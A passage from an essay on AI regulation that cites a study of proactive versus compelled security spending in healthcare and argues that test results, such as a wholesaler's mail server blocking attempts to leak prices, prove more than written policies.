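Security investment may also be less effective when it is compulsory. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested afterwards. The advantage was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment, perhaps because those organisations bought whatever satisfied the regulator. Rules for AI could have the same problem. But the organisations that invested voluntarily were probably more careful to begin with, which may explain some of the difference, and regulators can't rely on careless organisations to invest voluntarily.

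The paperwork criticism is therefore strongest against requirements that an organisation can meet by writing a document. Some documents are still essential. The wholesaler needs an inventory, which takes an afternoon to compile, because it can't restrict an assistant it has forgotten about. A regulator or customer can tell which documents are useful by asking for test results along with the policy. A test showing that the wholesaler's mail server blocked all 50 attempts to send out confidential prices is better evidence than a ten-page policy on protecting them.
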